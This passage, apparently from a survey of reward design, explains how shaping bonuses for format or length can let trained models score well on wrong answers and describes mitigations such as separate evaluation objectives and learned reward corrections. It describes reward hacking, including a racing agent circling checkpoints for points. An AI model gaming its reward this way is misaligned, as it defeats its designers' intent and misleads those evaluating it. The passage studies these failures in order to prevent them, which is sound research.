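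Whether the argument holds depends on what counts as shaping. Exact potential shaping adds nothing to exploit in the long run, because it cancels over the whole answer. The survey uses the term more broadly, and most of its examples are bonuses for length, format, style or grammar, which change an answer's total reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and correct formatting earns 0.2. A model that solves 10% of its problems and ignores the format gains an average of 0.2 points per answer by learning the format, but only 0.15 by learning to solve 25% of the problems. Formatting is probably easier to learn, so training may improve it first. If the bonus is large enough, a well-formatted wrong answer may score higher than a badly formatted right one.

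Yang and colleagues acknowledge that sparse rewards also have a weakness, since models trained on them can be right for the wrong reasons. They recommend developing reward shaping together with protection against reward hacking.

### Keeping guidance and goal apart

One option is to keep a separate objective for evaluation. Bratman, Singh and colleagues, in *Strong Mitigation*, distinguish the designer's objective reward, which evaluates the agent's behaviour, from the reward built into the agent to guide it. The objective can then be as sparse as the task requires, because the agent doesn't have to learn from it. It can also be slow or need a lot of computation, since it only has to score finished policies. In simulated tasks, the true reward can serve as this objective. Nobody has a true reward for a language model, so developers have to rely on people's judgments or on another model, which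 may share the errors of the training reward.

Another option is to remove the shaping before anyone audits the reward, either by learning it as a separate term, as AIRL does, or by searching for a simpler equivalent reward afterwards. Both methods remove only potential-based shaping. Any other progress bonus stays in the reward, which is helpful because such a bonus can change the best policy, so an auditor needs to see it. Random errors also stay, and in the small rewards that researchers have simplified this way, they were a large part of why the result was hard to read.

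Developers can also update the reward during training. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, a person writes a simple reward, and a neural network learns a correction to add to it:

new reward = written reward + learned correction

In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward and collects comparisons between that policy's episodes and those of a safer reference policy. It then fits the correction to all the comparisons collected so far. The method pushes the correction toward zero where the written reward already ranks two episodes correctly.

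Suppose the written reward gives a racing agent 30 points for circling through checkpoints and 20 for finishing, but people prefer the finish. A correction could fix the order by adding points to finishing or subtracting them from circling. The method favours subtracting points, because most known cases of reward hacking come from rewards that overrate some behaviour. This preference fades over the rounds, in case the assumption of overrating is wrong.

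On a set of tasks designed to provoke reward hacking, the method needed far fewer comparisons to perform well than learning a reward from scratch did. It also keeps the designer's original intent in readable form, though the correction is a neural network and may be as hard to interpret as any other.

A reward that is repeatedly updated to correct one agent's mistakes may also be of little use for training a new agent. Developers can check for this by training an agent from scratch with the final version of the reward.
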